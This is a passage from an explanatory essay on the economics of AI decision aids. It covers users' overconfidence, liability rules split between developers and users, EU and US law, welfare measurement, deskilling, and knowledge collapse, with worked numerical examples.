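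The second state is closest to the antibiotic example, where the 90% aid may be much better than none but is worse than it should be. Users have no reason to give up such a product, so the threat of losing them gives developers little reason to improve it. The model also leaves out people affected by users' decisions, such as patients and defendants, so a product that benefits its users but harms other people would count as a success.

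Checking reveals more in this model than in most real settings, because one check shows whether the product is safe. A doctor who checks one prediction learns whether the aid was right about that patient, but can't tell from it whether the aid is right 90% or 93% of the time.

The results also depend on how users learn. When Bashir and colleagues had users learn by trial and error instead of by copying, safe products persisted at higher checking costs, because some users kept trying strategies that involved checking. A hospital could create a similar effect by having someone check a random sample of cases even when the aid seems to be working well.

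### Reputation

A developer that sells a bad decision aid may lose future sales, but only if users discover the mistakes and blame the aid for them. Both are harder with advice than with a product such as a heater, because mistakes may emerge slowly and a hospital may blame the doctor who made the final decision.

The user in the Confidence Game has a similar problem because she sees how the agent performs only if she delegates to it. A good reputation also makes bluffing safer for the agent, because she attributes a failure to bad luck. In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh model AI systems that produce plausible but false output. They likewise find no simple relationship between reputational concerns and social welfare. A developer's concern for its reputation therefore doesn't guarantee that it will build an aid that is accurate enough.

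Reputation should give developers the most reason to fix frequent, obvious errors that users discover quickly. A programmer knows within minutes if an assistant's code will not run. Errors that cause harm slowly, or harm someone other than the user, are the most likely to persist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly says that AI companies in general have less reason to invest in safety when harm is delayed, spread over many people or hard to trace.

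### Expert buyers

Hospitals and courts buy many decision aids on behalf of the people who use them, and an organisation can test an aid far better than a single doctor. Suppose a developer claims 95% accuracy and the true figure is 90%. A hospital that tried the aid on about 200 past cases with known answers would usually detect the difference. It could then refuse to pay for accuracy it was not getting, and the developer would earn the full value of each real improvement.

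Buyers don't always run such tests. Some hospitals used the sepsis model in Sánchez's review without doing so. A test on past cases also cannot show how well doctors will do with the aid.

Expert buyers correct only one of the two distortions in Obidzinski and Oytana's model. There, the same person buys and uses the aid. If a hospital buys it instead, the hospital's beliefs determine the price and so affect the aid's accuracy, but the doctor's beliefs still determine how much she checks. A well-informed hospital could buy an aid that is right 93% of the time and give it to doctors who would check it half as much as they should because they think it is right 96.5% of the time.

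### Rivals who correct false beliefs

Obidzinski and Oytana suggest that competition might give a developer a reason to correct users' beliefs about rivals' products, though they leave the details to future research.

Suppose one developer in the antibiotic example sells the 90% aid and another sells the 93% aid, which costs $1.50 more per patient to produce. Doctors who notice only half of the errors think the aids are 95% and 96.5% accurate, so they will pay only about $1.05 more for the better one. That doesn't cover the extra cost, and the better aid loses to its competitor. If doctors knew the true figures, they would pay about $1.93 more, enough for the better aid's developer to cover the extra cost and make a profit. Unlike the monopolist, this developer gains by correcting doctors' beliefs about accuracy.

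The developer would still have to convince doctors, who have good reason to doubt what one company says about another's product. It would probably need an independent test. It would have to pay for the test or persuade someone else to, and any other company with an accurate aid would share the benefit.

Competition can also push developers the other way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a company delaying a release to do more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor. The risk is greater if customers can't see what the testing achieved.

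Rivals are also unlikely to correct users' beliefs about weaknesses their products share. If every aid on the market misses the same kind of tumour, perhaps because the developers trained them on similar scans, no developer gains by telling radiologists to look for it.

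## Who should pay when over-trusted advice causes harm

In the antibiotic example, the doctor was assumed to pay for all the harm her mistakes cause. A developer selling to an overconfident doctor then stopped improving its aid at 90% accuracy, although 93% would have been best for society. If a court made the developer pay some of the damages, the developer would have a reason to improve the aid further. But the doctor would then lose less from a mistake, so she would check the aid's advice less. The patient can receive the same compensation either way, so economists judge liability rules mainly by how they change what users and developers do.

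### The case for making the user pay

Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, studied products that can injure bystanders, such as a lawnmower that flings a stone at a neighbour. They found that if the owner can afford to pay for all the harm, it is best to make her do so. She will then mow carefully and pay extra for a better guard, because both reduce the damages she expects to owe. Manufacturers will therefore fit the guard whenever it is worth its cost.

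The same reasoning applies to a decision aid. In the antibiotic example, a doctor with accurate beliefs will pay enough to make the 93% aid profitable. A court that makes her pay for all the harm doesn't need to know how accurate the aid should have been or how carefully she thought about the case.

The argument assumes that users can pay, can see how safe the product is and understand the risk. Hay and Spier also consider users who can't pay. If a mistake does $1 million of damage and the user has only $200,000, they propose that she pay the $200,000 and the manufacturer pay the other $800,000. When users are all alike, this gives the manufacturer the right incentive to invest in safety, though the user is still too careless. When users differ, the rule can backfire because the manufacturer raises its price to cover the damages, and the safest users may be the first to stop buying.

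Many doctors and hospitals have insurance, so inability to pay is probably not the main problem with decision aids. Hay and Spier acknowledge that their result may also fail when consumers misjudge risk, and overconfidence in an aid is a misjudgment of this kind.

### How overconfidence changes the answer

Obidzinski and Oytana's third proposition is that full user liability is best if the user's beliefs are accurate, but that making the developer share liability can be better if the user is overconfident. This depends on how the change affects the aid's accuracy and how carefully the user checks its advice.

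The table applies their formulas to the antibiotic example, assuming the doctor notices only half of the aid's errors. Social cost is per patient and includes what the developer spends to raise accuracy above 89%.

| Doctor's liability share | Accuracy the developer chooses | Doctor's checking effort | Harmful prescriptions per 1,000 "bacterial" predictions | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 0.25 | 88 | $7.33 |
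| 75% | 91% | 0.17 | 82 | $7.14 |
| 50% | 92% | 0.10 | 76 | $7.03 |
| 25% | 93% | 0.04 | 68 | $6.98 |
| 0% | 94% | 0 | 60 | $7.00 |
| Best possible | 93% | 0.35 | 58 | $6.74 |

Here the developer should pay most of the damages. When it pays a larger share, it builds a better aid, which prevents more harm than the doctor causes by checking less. But no division of liability reaches the best outcome, because anything that makes the developer invest more also makes the doctor check less.

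The result reverses if the doctor instead overrates every aid by five percentage points. She then pays the full value of each improvement, so the developer builds the 94% aid whoever is liable. Giving the developer a share of the liability only reduces her checking. Social cost is $6.93 if she bears all the liability and $7.00 if the developer does.

In general, the effect of liability on accuracy depends on how fast the doctor's belief about the aid's accuracy rises as the aid improves. If her belief rises faster than true accuracy, the developer overinvests, and making it liable brings accuracy down towards the right level. If her belief rises more slowly, the developer underinvests. Liability then gives it a reason to reduce errors, because it has to pay for them. But a more accurate aid also makes the doctor check less, so the developer has to pay for some of the harm she would have prevented.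 This could even lead the developer to make the aid less accurate.

Reducing the doctor's share can also make her check either more or less. Paying a smaller share gives her less reason to check, but if the developer responds by building a less accurate aid, there are more errors for her to catch. She checks more if the second effect is larger.

A policymaker would therefore need to know how doctors' beliefs respond to accuracy, and Obidzinski and Oytana concede that this response probably varies between aids and settings. Their result is a good reason to doubt that users should always pay for all the harm, but a court could not use it to decide what share to choose.

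### A minimum standard of accuracy

An earlier version of the model, in Obidzinski and Oytana's *Advisory algorithms and liability rules* (2022), led to clearer recommendations. In that version, the user either checks or doesn't, and overconfidence always leads the developer to invest too little. If the developer pays for all the harm, the user never checks. The best division of liability therefore gives the user just enough to make her check and the developer the rest. If checking isn't worthwhile for society, the developer should pay for all the harm.

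The 2022 paper also favoured a negligence rule, under which the developer pays for all the harm if its aid falls below a minimum accuracy, and the user pays for it otherwise. The paper concluded that this rule would generally achieve the best possible outcome.

In the antibiotic example, a standard of 93% works better than any division of liability in the table. The developer would meet it, because otherwise it would have to pay for all the harm. The overconfident doctor would still check half as much as she should, but social cost would fall to $6.82.

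The standard is hard to set. Courts know less than developers about what an improvement would cost, and establishing whether a developer was careless may require experts to examine a system that even its makers don't fully understand. If the standard is too low, overconfident users won't notice that the aid they get is poor. If it is too high, the developer may ignore it and accept liability, and users will stop checking. In the 2025 version, Obidzinski and Oytana add that a minimum standard cannot help when overconfidence makes accuracy too high. They present the rule as an alternative with some advantages, not a general solution.

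### When users cannot see how accurate an aid is

Developers may deserve a share of liability even if users are not overconfident. In De Chiara and colleagues' model, experts such as doctors and lawyers judge risk correctly but can't see how much a developer has invested in its decision aid. They know only the aid's baseline accuracy, the accuracy that freely available technology can achieve.

This undermines Hay and Spier's argument, because experts who can't see an improvement won't pay more for it, and a developer that owes no damages then has no reason to make it. Making the developer liable gives it a reason to invest, but experts then have less reason to check the advice and may take risks because someone else will pay. Making the experts liable instead can be the better rule only if it makes them check the advice.

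In one of their illustrations, a risky choice such as surgery earns the expert 4 but harms a client by 20 if conditions are bad, which happens 30% of the time. The expert also loses 4 in reputation if she causes harm. Checking costs her 0.2 and exposes 80% of the cases in which the AI has made up its answer. With these values, the better rule depends on the baseline:

| Baseline accuracy | Better rule | What happens under it |
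|---|---|---|
| Below 57% | No difference | Nobody uses the aid |
| 57% to 83% | User pays | The expert checks advice to take the risk |
| 83% to 95% | Developer pays | The developer improves the aid and the expert stops checking |
| Above 95% | Developer pays | The developer improves the aid, which nobody would have checked anyway |

In the third row, a liable expert would still have checked, but the improvement to the aid is worth more than the checks. The right rule could therefore change as technology improves, so a law written for today's aids might not suit later ones.

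In this model, a better baseline can also leave society worse off overall. An expert who owes no damages may still check in order to protect her reputation, but she stops once the baseline is good enough. Checking may still be worthwhile for society at that point, but she ignores the compensation that the developer would have to pay. Better checking can also backfire, because a developer that expects experts to catch its errors may invest less in preventing them.

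De Chiara and colleagues also consider making the developer pay only if the expert checked the advice. This rule encourages checking, but some experts would check only to shift liability to the developer, and a court would need proof that they had checked. If the aid were very accurate, experts would not bother to check, so the developer would again have no reason to invest.

Some developers accept liability voluntarily. In 2023 Microsoft promised to protect paying customers if copyright owners sued them over material its AI generated. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can convince customers that the developer will invest in avoiding these problems, since it will bear the cost if it doesn't.

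### What developer liability does to prices

Making developers pay can also keep a useful system from the people who would benefit from it. Obidzinski and Oytana's model of inattentive users illustrates this with a system that handles some situations itself and leaves the rest to the user. The model fits a partly self-driving car better than a decision aid, but similar pricing problems could arise with both. Stepping in takes effort valued at 40, and the user does it less well when she rarely has to.

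| System's autonomy | Chance that the user must step in | Expected harm when she does | Development cost | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system | 100% | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| Low | 60% | 20 | 5 | 41 |
| High | 20% | 30 | 25 | 39 |

High autonomy is best for society, but a developer that owes no damages earns more from the version with low autonomy. If the developer must pay for all the harm and sells to everyone, it earns more from the version with high autonomy.

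However, a quarter of the users in this example don't realise they are inattentive. They undervalue a system that would prevent their mistakes, so they will pay less for it. A liable developer can earn more by raising the price and selling only to the other three quarters. Whichever version it then sells, social cost is higher than the 41 it would be if users were liable and everyone bought the low-autonomy system.

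If every user knows her own limits and can be more attentive with some effort, the model again supports making users pay for all the harm. As in Hay and Spier's argument, the prospect of harm already lowers the price the developer can charge.

### Making developers pay when nobody was careless

Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, propose a rule they call manufacturer residual liability. If a robot's operator was careless, she pays. If only the victim was careless, he bears the loss. If both took proper care, the manufacturer pays, even if the robot had no defect.

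This rule doesn't rely on buyers recognising which robots are safer. Manufacturers add the damages they expect to pay to their prices, so in a competitive market a safer robot can be cheaper. Manufacturers also have a reason to build in records of how people use the robots, because evidence of carelessness would save them money. However, careful operators may use robots too much, since they no longer pay for accidents. Guerra and colleagues suggest correcting this by having manufacturers charge for each use.

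The proposal is harder to apply to advice. A court can tell whether a surgeon used a robot on the wrong patient or ignored an alarm, but it can rarely tell whether a radiologist thought hard about a scan before agreeing with the software. If courts treated everyone who looked at the scan as careful, the developer would pay for nearly all the harm from over-reliance, and users would lose much of their financial reason to check.

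### How liability changes doctors' use of AI

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that a user's liability depends on whether she followed the aid or rejected its advice, although the models usually assume it is the same in both cases. More than 1,300 people considered malpractice cases in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that missing something an AI had caught could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI. According to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, jurors were less likely to blame a radiologist who had agreed with the AI than one who had disagreed with it.

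This could encourage over-reliance. In the earlier acceptance-rule example, the user accepted advice from any aid that was right at least 80% of the time. If a mistake made by following advice still costs her $10 but a mistake of her own costs $20, the threshold falls to 75%. Like Kentucky's judges, she would have a reason to follow advice that she does not think is better.

Some changes might reduce this pressure. Jurors were more lenient when they learned the AI's error rate. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, a follow-up experiment with 282 people, nearly 75% of jurors found that a radiologist who reviewed the scan only once had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% when the radiologist had reviewed it twice and made the same mistake. A second reading could help patients, but it could also become a routine that protects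 the doctor without finding anything new. The jurors were ordinary people judging short written cases, whereas real trials involve expert witnesses and long argument.

Liability also depends on the standard that courts apply. In *Artificial Intelligence on Call*, Dai and Singh (2021) compare using the AI's advice to help enforce the existing standard of care with a proposal to make the advice itself the standard. Under the proposal, a doctor who rejected the advice could be liable for that alone, even if she had followed normal practice.

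Liability can also affect which patients benefit from AI. A US federal rule, section 92.210, requires healthcare providers to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce discrimination in the decision tools they use. Luan, Singh and Dai (2026), in *Algorithm Design and Physician Liability*, model a doctor using a decision aid that is less accurate for disadvantaged patients. She owes damages if she follows wrong advice about one of them. If the damages are small, she uses the aid less for these patients, whom the liability was meant to protect. If the damages are larger, the developer loses enough business that it makes the aid more accurate for them, and she uses it more again.

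### Statutes and court cases

The European Union has moved towards making developers pay. Its revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers products sold from 9 December 2026 and defines software, including AI, as a product. A person injured by a defective product does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If a defective decision aid and a careless doctor together injure a patient, the patient can claim the full amount from the developer, which may then try to recover part of it from the doctor under national law.

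The directive does not make developers pay for every wrong prediction. The victim must normally show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. An aid that is wrong 7% of the time may still be safe enough, so this test may work like a minimum standard of accuracy. Courts can presume a defect in some cases that are too technically complex for the victim to prove. They must also consider how people can be expected to use the product, and the directive's preamble gives a user's lack of concentration as an example. A developer may therefore find it hard to argue that only an unusually careless doctor would have trusted its aid.

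The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. A patient could use it after a missed tumour, but a defendant jailed because of a faulty risk score usually could not. A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to claim for a wider range of harms under national laws on fault, but the European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

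The EU's AI Act regulates how developers design high-risk systems and how organisations use them. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name, and disregard the system's output. The article does not specify who must compensate a victim. These rules were originally due to apply from August 2026 for most high-risk uses, including many in courts and public services, and from August 2027 for products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the technical standards were not ready.

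In the United States, juries often divide fault between the parties. *Benavides v. Tesla* is a clear recent example, although it concerned a driving system rather than an adviser. In 2019 a driver in Florida was using Tesla's Autopilot when he reached down for his phone, and the car killed one person and seriously injured another. He said he had trusted the technology too much. In August 2025 a federal jury assigned 67% of the fault to him and 33% to Tesla.

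The jury put the victims' losses at about $129 million and Tesla's share at about $43 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which courts use to punish and deter. Tesla's total of about $243 million was nearly twice the harm, even though the jury put most of the fault on the driver. In the economic models, by contrast, the developer's and user's shares always add up to the harm. Punitive damages can give a developer a strong reason to invest without reducing what the user owes, but developers may find them hard to predict.

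### Blaming people who cannot check

Critics of human oversight think the law often blames the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compared the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. When the system fails, the operator, who may have had little control over what happened, takes the blame, which protects the reputations of the company and its technology.

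Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies require. He thought the policies were also harmful because they let agencies adopt flawed algorithms on the assurance that a person will catch the mistakes.

Much of the evidence on over-reliance supports this criticism, since even experienced radiologists and people made to stop and think often made mistakes when the advice was bad. A law that requires such people to be aware of automation bias may change who is responsible for these mistakes but do little to prevent them.

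Defenders of oversight can reply that some people catch mistakes, as Allegheny County's call workers did with many scores that were too low. If the law stopped holding such workers responsible, it could discourage useful checks. Article 14 also puts its main design duty on the developer, so a company that sells a system nobody can supervise properly may itself be breaking the law.

The economic models support the critics more than might be expected. In these models, user liability is worth having largely because it leads to useful checking. If users have no realistic way to find the errors, making them pay adds little except a reason to avoid the aid. In that case, making the developer pay is the better rule in both De Chiara and colleagues' model and the 2022 version of Obidzinski and Oytana's.

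Green proposed that agencies should have to show evidence that human oversight works before they rely on it. After an accident, courts could similarly find out how often competent users, given the same information and the same few minutes, catch the kind of error that caused the harm. If most of them catch it, there is a good case for making the user pay a substantial share of the damages. If almost none do, the user's failure to catch it is weak evidence of carelessness.

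## Whose beliefs count when welfare is measured

The social cost figures for the antibiotic example are based on the aid's true accuracy, not the accuracy the doctor believed it had. Economists usually measure a product's benefit by what people are willing to pay for it. That measure would give different figures, because an overconfident user pays for more accuracy than the aid has.

Suppose an aid costs $1 per decision to provide. Its users think it brings them $1.40, but the true benefit is $0.60. A study based on willingness to pay would record a gain of $0.40, and a study based on results would record a loss of $0.40.

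The problem would not be visible in the developer's profits or its customers' satisfaction. If the developer charges $1.20 per use and sells a million uses, it makes a $200,000 profit, and its customers believe they are $200,000 better off too. They have actually lost $600,000, so the developer and its customers together are $400,000 worse off.

### Trouble in Happyville

Portney (1992), in *Trouble in Happyville*, asked readers of a policy journal to imagine a town of 1,000 adults who all believe a natural substance in their drinking water may cause cancer. Each would pay $1,000 a year to remove it. Ten leading risk assessors found no sign that it causes cancer, even at much higher doses, but the residents distrust officials and are still frightened. Portney asked whether the yearly benefit of removing the substance is $1,000,000, zero or something in between. He also asked anyone who answered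 $1,000,000 whether a court should make a company pay that much in damages if its pollution had put the substance in the water.

Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Regulation in Happyville*, distinguish two kinds of official. A populist maximises welfare as measured by citizens' beliefs, while a paternalist uses his own beliefs, which in this story are correct. The populist would build any water treatment plant that cost less than $1,000 per resident per year. The paternalist might build one too, because he has to consider how citizens respond. For example, if each resident spends $300 a year on bottled water, and a plant costing $200 per resident a year would persuade them to drink from the tap, building it saves each resident $100 a year, even though the water was always safe.

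An overconfident user's false belief is too optimistic rather than too pessimistic, but how users respond to a policy matters in the same way. A paternalist might want to ban the aid that costs its users $0.40 per decision. If they would then switch to an untested free chatbot whose advice costs them $0.70 per decision, he should allow the aid, unless he could also stop them from using the chatbot.

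### The case for each measure

Obidzinski and Oytana choose the paternalist measure. They regard overconfidence in an aid as a psychological mistake that leads users to make decisions they may later regret.

Another argument for this measure is that beliefs are easy to manipulate. If an advertisement convinces users that the aid is worth $1.60 instead of $1.40, the populist measure of welfare rises by $0.20 per decision, although the aid is no better. A regulator who used the populist measure would reward the developer for misleading people.

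Defenders of willingness to pay reply that officials have no better evidence of what people want than people's own free choices. Law & Liberty's *Can Behavioral Economics Justify the Unbound Regulator?* quotes Jane Austen's *Emma*: "You must be the best judge of your own happiness." A passage in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2020) argues that officials probably also share the biases of the people they regulate but have less reason to correct them. Econlib's *Escaping Paternalism Book Club Part 4* discusses a book by Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman, who say that any case for paternalism is incomplete if it considers only the biases of private citizens.

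Officials may not know an aid's true accuracy either. The hospitals that used the sepsis model, for example, did not know how many cases it missed. Software that helps doctors find growths in the bowel did well in early randomised trials, but Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, note that more recent studies of everyday use have questioned the benefit. A regulator who trusted the early trials may have been as overconfident in the software as its users were.

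If a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that users are right about the $1.40 and a 50% chance that his own estimate of $0.60 is right, the expected benefit is $1, which is what the aid costs. He should oppose the aid only if he thinks his estimate is more likely to be right than theirs.

These objections are stronger against officials who claim to know what people want than against officials who test an aid. A regulator can measure how often a doctor's software is right on a thousand past cases without knowing what the doctor wants. This suggests a compromise in which the regulator takes the probabilities from the best available tests and the value of each outcome from the people it affects. Salanié and Treich (2005), in *Designing a public regulation when risk perceptions differ comparing paternalism and populism*, point out that the public and experts often keep disagreeing about risks,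 so even a regulator with good evidence may have to defend a decision that most users think is wrong.

### Mistakes and preferences

Obidzinski and Oytana distinguish a false belief from an unusual preference. An unusual preference isn't a mistake, so the law should not necessarily correct it.

A user who likes an aid because it saves effort is not making a mistake. Suppose $0.50 of the $1.40 she would pay is for saved effort and $0.90 is for better decisions, but the improvement in her decisions is worth only $0.10. The true benefit is then $0.60. An official who dismissed the saved effort as laziness would count only $0.10. If the aid's cost fell from $1 to $0.50, he would still oppose it, even though its true benefit would now exceed its cost.

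Her behaviour alone does not show how much of what she pays is due to a mistake. A better test is whether she would still buy the aid, and check it as little, if she knew how accurate it was.

Some remedies help people who are mistaken without hindering those who are not. Berg and Gigerenzer, in *Psychology implies paternalism?*, call this goal "asymmetric paternalism". Showing an aid's tested accuracy on the screen hardly burdens a well-informed user. A compulsory 30-second wait before each recommendation, like the one in Buçinca's experiment with meals, delays everybody.

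### Harm and benefit to other people

So far the example has left out patients and defendants. Suppose the aid's mistakes also cause patients $0.30 of harm per decision, which users don't pay for. Users believe the harm is $0.10, while patients, who are suspicious of the software, believe it is $0.60.

| Measure, per decision | Benefit to users | Harm to patients | Cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
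| What users will pay | $1.40 | Not counted | $1.00 | +$0.40 |
| Users' beliefs about benefit and harm | $1.40 | $0.10 | $1.00 | +$0.30 |
| Users' beliefs about benefit, patients' about harm | $1.40 | $0.60 | $1.00 | −$0.20 |
| True probabilities | $0.60 | $0.30 | $1.00 | −$0.70 |

A populist would have to decide whose beliefs to use, and here that choice determines whether the aid counts as a gain or a loss. The argument from *Emma* doesn't help, because a doctor deciding how much to rely on an aid is partly judging someone else's happiness.

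Willingness to pay can also be too low. If the aid prevented $0.70 of harm to patients instead of causing any, it would be worth $1.30 in total, more than its $1 cost. But users who knew that their own benefit was only $0.60 would not buy it. Overconfident users would, so their mistake would leave society better off. A regulator who corrected their beliefs would also have to subsidise the aid or make hospitals buy it.

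### When a more accurate aid lowers welfare

An aid can make people more accurate and still leave them worse off, if it raises their confidence much more than their accuracy. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*. People answered yes-or-no questions that needed some reasoning and said how likely they were to be right. Without help, they were right 66% of the time and thought they were right 70% of the time.

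In a second experiment, some people could change their answers after seeing a language model's answers. Having this option raised their accuracy by 5.6 to 7 percentage points. Their overconfidence also grew, by 4.2 points if they saw only the model's answer and by 7.6 points if they also saw how confident the model was. Showing the model's confidence did not significantly improve accuracy, probably because the models were badly overconfident themselves.

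Overconfidence is harmful when a person risks something on being right, but not when she only has to give an answer. For example, a doctor who is too sure of a diagnosis may choose a more aggressive treatment, and a company that is too sure of a forecast may build too large a factory.

Sun and colleagues model this with a person whose true chance of being right is *p* but who believes it is *p* + *b*. She chooses how much effort, *e*, to put into acting on her answer, which is different from the effort of checking it. In a simple version, she earns *e* if she is right and nothing if she is wrong, and the effort costs her half its square. Her best choice, given what she believes, is *e* = *p* + *b*. Her welfare, calculated with the true probability, is

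*p*(*p* + *b*) − ½(*p* + *b*)² = (*p*² − *b*²) ÷ 2.

The last two rows of the table use Sun's results, with the smaller gain in accuracy and the larger increase in overconfidence.

| | Chance of being right, *p* | Overestimate, *b* | Effort | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old aid | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.175 |
| More accurate aid, same overestimate | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.206 |
| More accurate aid, larger overestimate | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.150 |
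| Sun's participants alone | 0.66 | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.217 |
| Sun's participants with a language model | 0.716 | 0.116 | 0.832 | 0.250 |

In the third row, the user is right more often than with the old aid, but she is now certain of her answers and commits too much to them. She believes her expected payoff has risen from 0.245 to 0.500, so she might pay up to 0.255 for an upgrade that makes her worse off by 0.025.

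Welfare falls below its original level only if overconfidence increases by a very large amount. With *p* at 0.65, the overestimate has to rise from 10 points to more than about 27. Sun and colleagues measured a much smaller increase, and in this version of the model their participants gained from the language model's help.

In the simple version, more accuracy always helps if the overestimate stays the same. Sun and colleagues show that this may not hold with other effort costs. Suppose a project pays $1.30 per unit of investment if the user's answer is right, and the first unit costs $1. With a 50% chance of being right, she should not invest, because a unit returns only $0.65 on average. But she thinks her chance is 80% and expects a return of $1.04, so she invests a little. A better aid raises her true chance to 60% and her belief to 90%, which leaves her overestimate at 30 percentage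 points. The average return is still too low at $0.78, but she now thinks it is $1.17. With the exponential cost function that Sun and colleagues use, she invests four times as much and her average loss more than triples.

Researchers have not measured how much people's commitments in real jobs depend on their confidence in AI advice, so we can't tell how common such losses are.

### Loss of skill

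Some costs appear only after people have used an aid for months. One is that they may become worse at the task without it.

The best-known evidence is a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews. It followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, the figure was 22.4% for examinations they did without AI. The researchers did not assign patients to the two periods at random, so the later patients may have differed from the earlier ones.

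Two other studies found no such decline. Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of similar software. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before | With software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

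Neither group's results after removal differed significantly from its results before. The apparent improvement among inexperienced doctors almost disappeared after adjustment for differences between patients and other factors, so they had not learned from the software either. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) describes a three-year, single-centre study by Okumura and colleagues. Doctors who were already good at finding growths got better even without the software, and the others did not get worse. But some of the researchers had developed the software.

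The Polish and Norwegian results conflict less than they seem to. Both are consistent with an 11% to 24% fall in experienced doctors' odds of finding a growth when they work without the software, although the two studies counted different kinds of growth. A moderate loss of skill is therefore possible but not established.

The harm from such a loss would depend on how often people work without the aid. Suppose an aid helps doctors find growths in three more patients per 100 when they use it, but makes them miss growths in six more per 100 when they don't. Patients as a whole benefit if the doctors use it in more than two thirds of examinations. This calculation assumes that doctors who have lost skill can still catch the aid's mistakes.

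Users may not notice that their skills are declining, and if they don't, their willingness to pay will not reflect the loss. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes a four-week study of 67 people who judged whether news headlines and images were genuine. They were 21% more accurate with a chatbot's help, but by the fourth week their accuracy without it on new items was 15 percentage points lower than before the study. About a quarter of them felt they were improving even as their performance fell.

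The study used only about 50 news items and lasted a month, so it can't show whether the decline would continue or how quickly people would recover. People tended to do better on their own later when the chatbot asked guiding questions instead of giving answers, though the questions slowed them down at first.

### Knowledge collapse

A person who works through a difficult problem often learns something that other people can use. If an aid saves her the work, they lose that benefit, even if she gains. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models what happens when many people use such an aid. Nobody in the model overrates the aid, so paternalists and populists would agree on its value to each user. Both would still misjudge its effect on society if they counted only that value.

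The model divides knowledge into general knowledge and knowledge of a particular case. Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of an investor, who needs general knowledge of stocks and bonds and also knowledge of her own plans and tolerance for risk. In the model, general knowledge is shared and goes out of date unless people keep adding to it, and knowledge of a particular case is useless without it.

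People make an effort to learn because it helps with their own case, and in doing so they add a little to general knowledge. An aid that gives good advice about each case reduces their reason to learn. Everyone's decisions improve at first, but the stock of general knowledge shrinks, which makes everyone's decisions worse later and gives people even less reason to learn. In one version of the model,

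welfare = (chance of being right about the general question) × (chance of being right about the case) − cost of effort.

The table applies the formulas to a society that has had the same aid long enough for its general knowledge to settle at a new level. The parameter values are invented, and the disutility of effort is again half the square of effort.

| Right about the case with no effort | Effort people choose | Right about the general question | Right about both | Welfare |
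|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% (no aid) | 0.267 | 86% | 53% | 0.50 |
| 78% | 0.112 | 80% | 64% | 0.63 |
| 89% | 0.051 | 73% | 65% | 0.64 |
| 94% | 0.024 | 65% | 61% | 0.61 |
| 98% | 0.005 | 49% | 48% | 0.48 |
| 99.6% | 0.001 | 30% | 30% | 0.30 |

Making the aid more accurate helps society until its advice is right about 89% of the time. Further improvements do harm, and by 98% society is worse off than with no aid. No user has a reason to stop using it, because one person's learning makes almost no difference to general knowledge.

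"Collapse" refers to a more extreme case, in which general knowledge disappears entirely. It can happen if people reduce their effort by more than 4% whenever the reward for it falls by 1%. Once the advice passes a certain level of accuracy, general knowledge eventually disappears, however much there was at first. Below that level, a society keeps its general knowledge if it starts with enough and loses it all otherwise. The table assumes that effort falls by only 1% for the same drop in reward, which rules out collapse, but welfare still falls once the advice is accurate enough.

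Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could add noise to an aid's advice to limit its accuracy. If general knowledge were already too low, the regulator would first block the advice completely until people had rebuilt that knowledge. In their model, better ways of sharing what people learn always increase welfare. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues qualify this in a later paper, *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*. They find that an AI system that pools people's knowledge may not reliably improve learning if it updates too quickly, while systems trained on local or specialised data do improve it.

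### Objections to the model

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that nobody has measured how strongly people's effort responds to AI. They expect the response to vary between jobs, since doctors and lawyers have licences, reputations and professional pride to protect. This is a good reason to doubt that collapse is likely everywhere, but a weaker objection to the claim that an aid can be too accurate for society's good, because that claim doesn't require such a strong response.

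They also object that AI can produce general knowledge itself, as AlphaFold does when it predicts protein structures. Acemoglu and colleagues consider this in an extension of the model. If AI adds a constant flow of general knowledge, the total no longer falls to zero, but more accurate case-by-case advice still reduces it. In another extension, AI gets better at pooling what people learn as its advice improves, and the original results hold only if the pooling improves slowly enough. The effect on general knowledge therefore depends on whether AI adds it faster than people stop producing it, which probably differs between fields. Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to contribute most where a computer can check its work, as it can with mathematical proofs.

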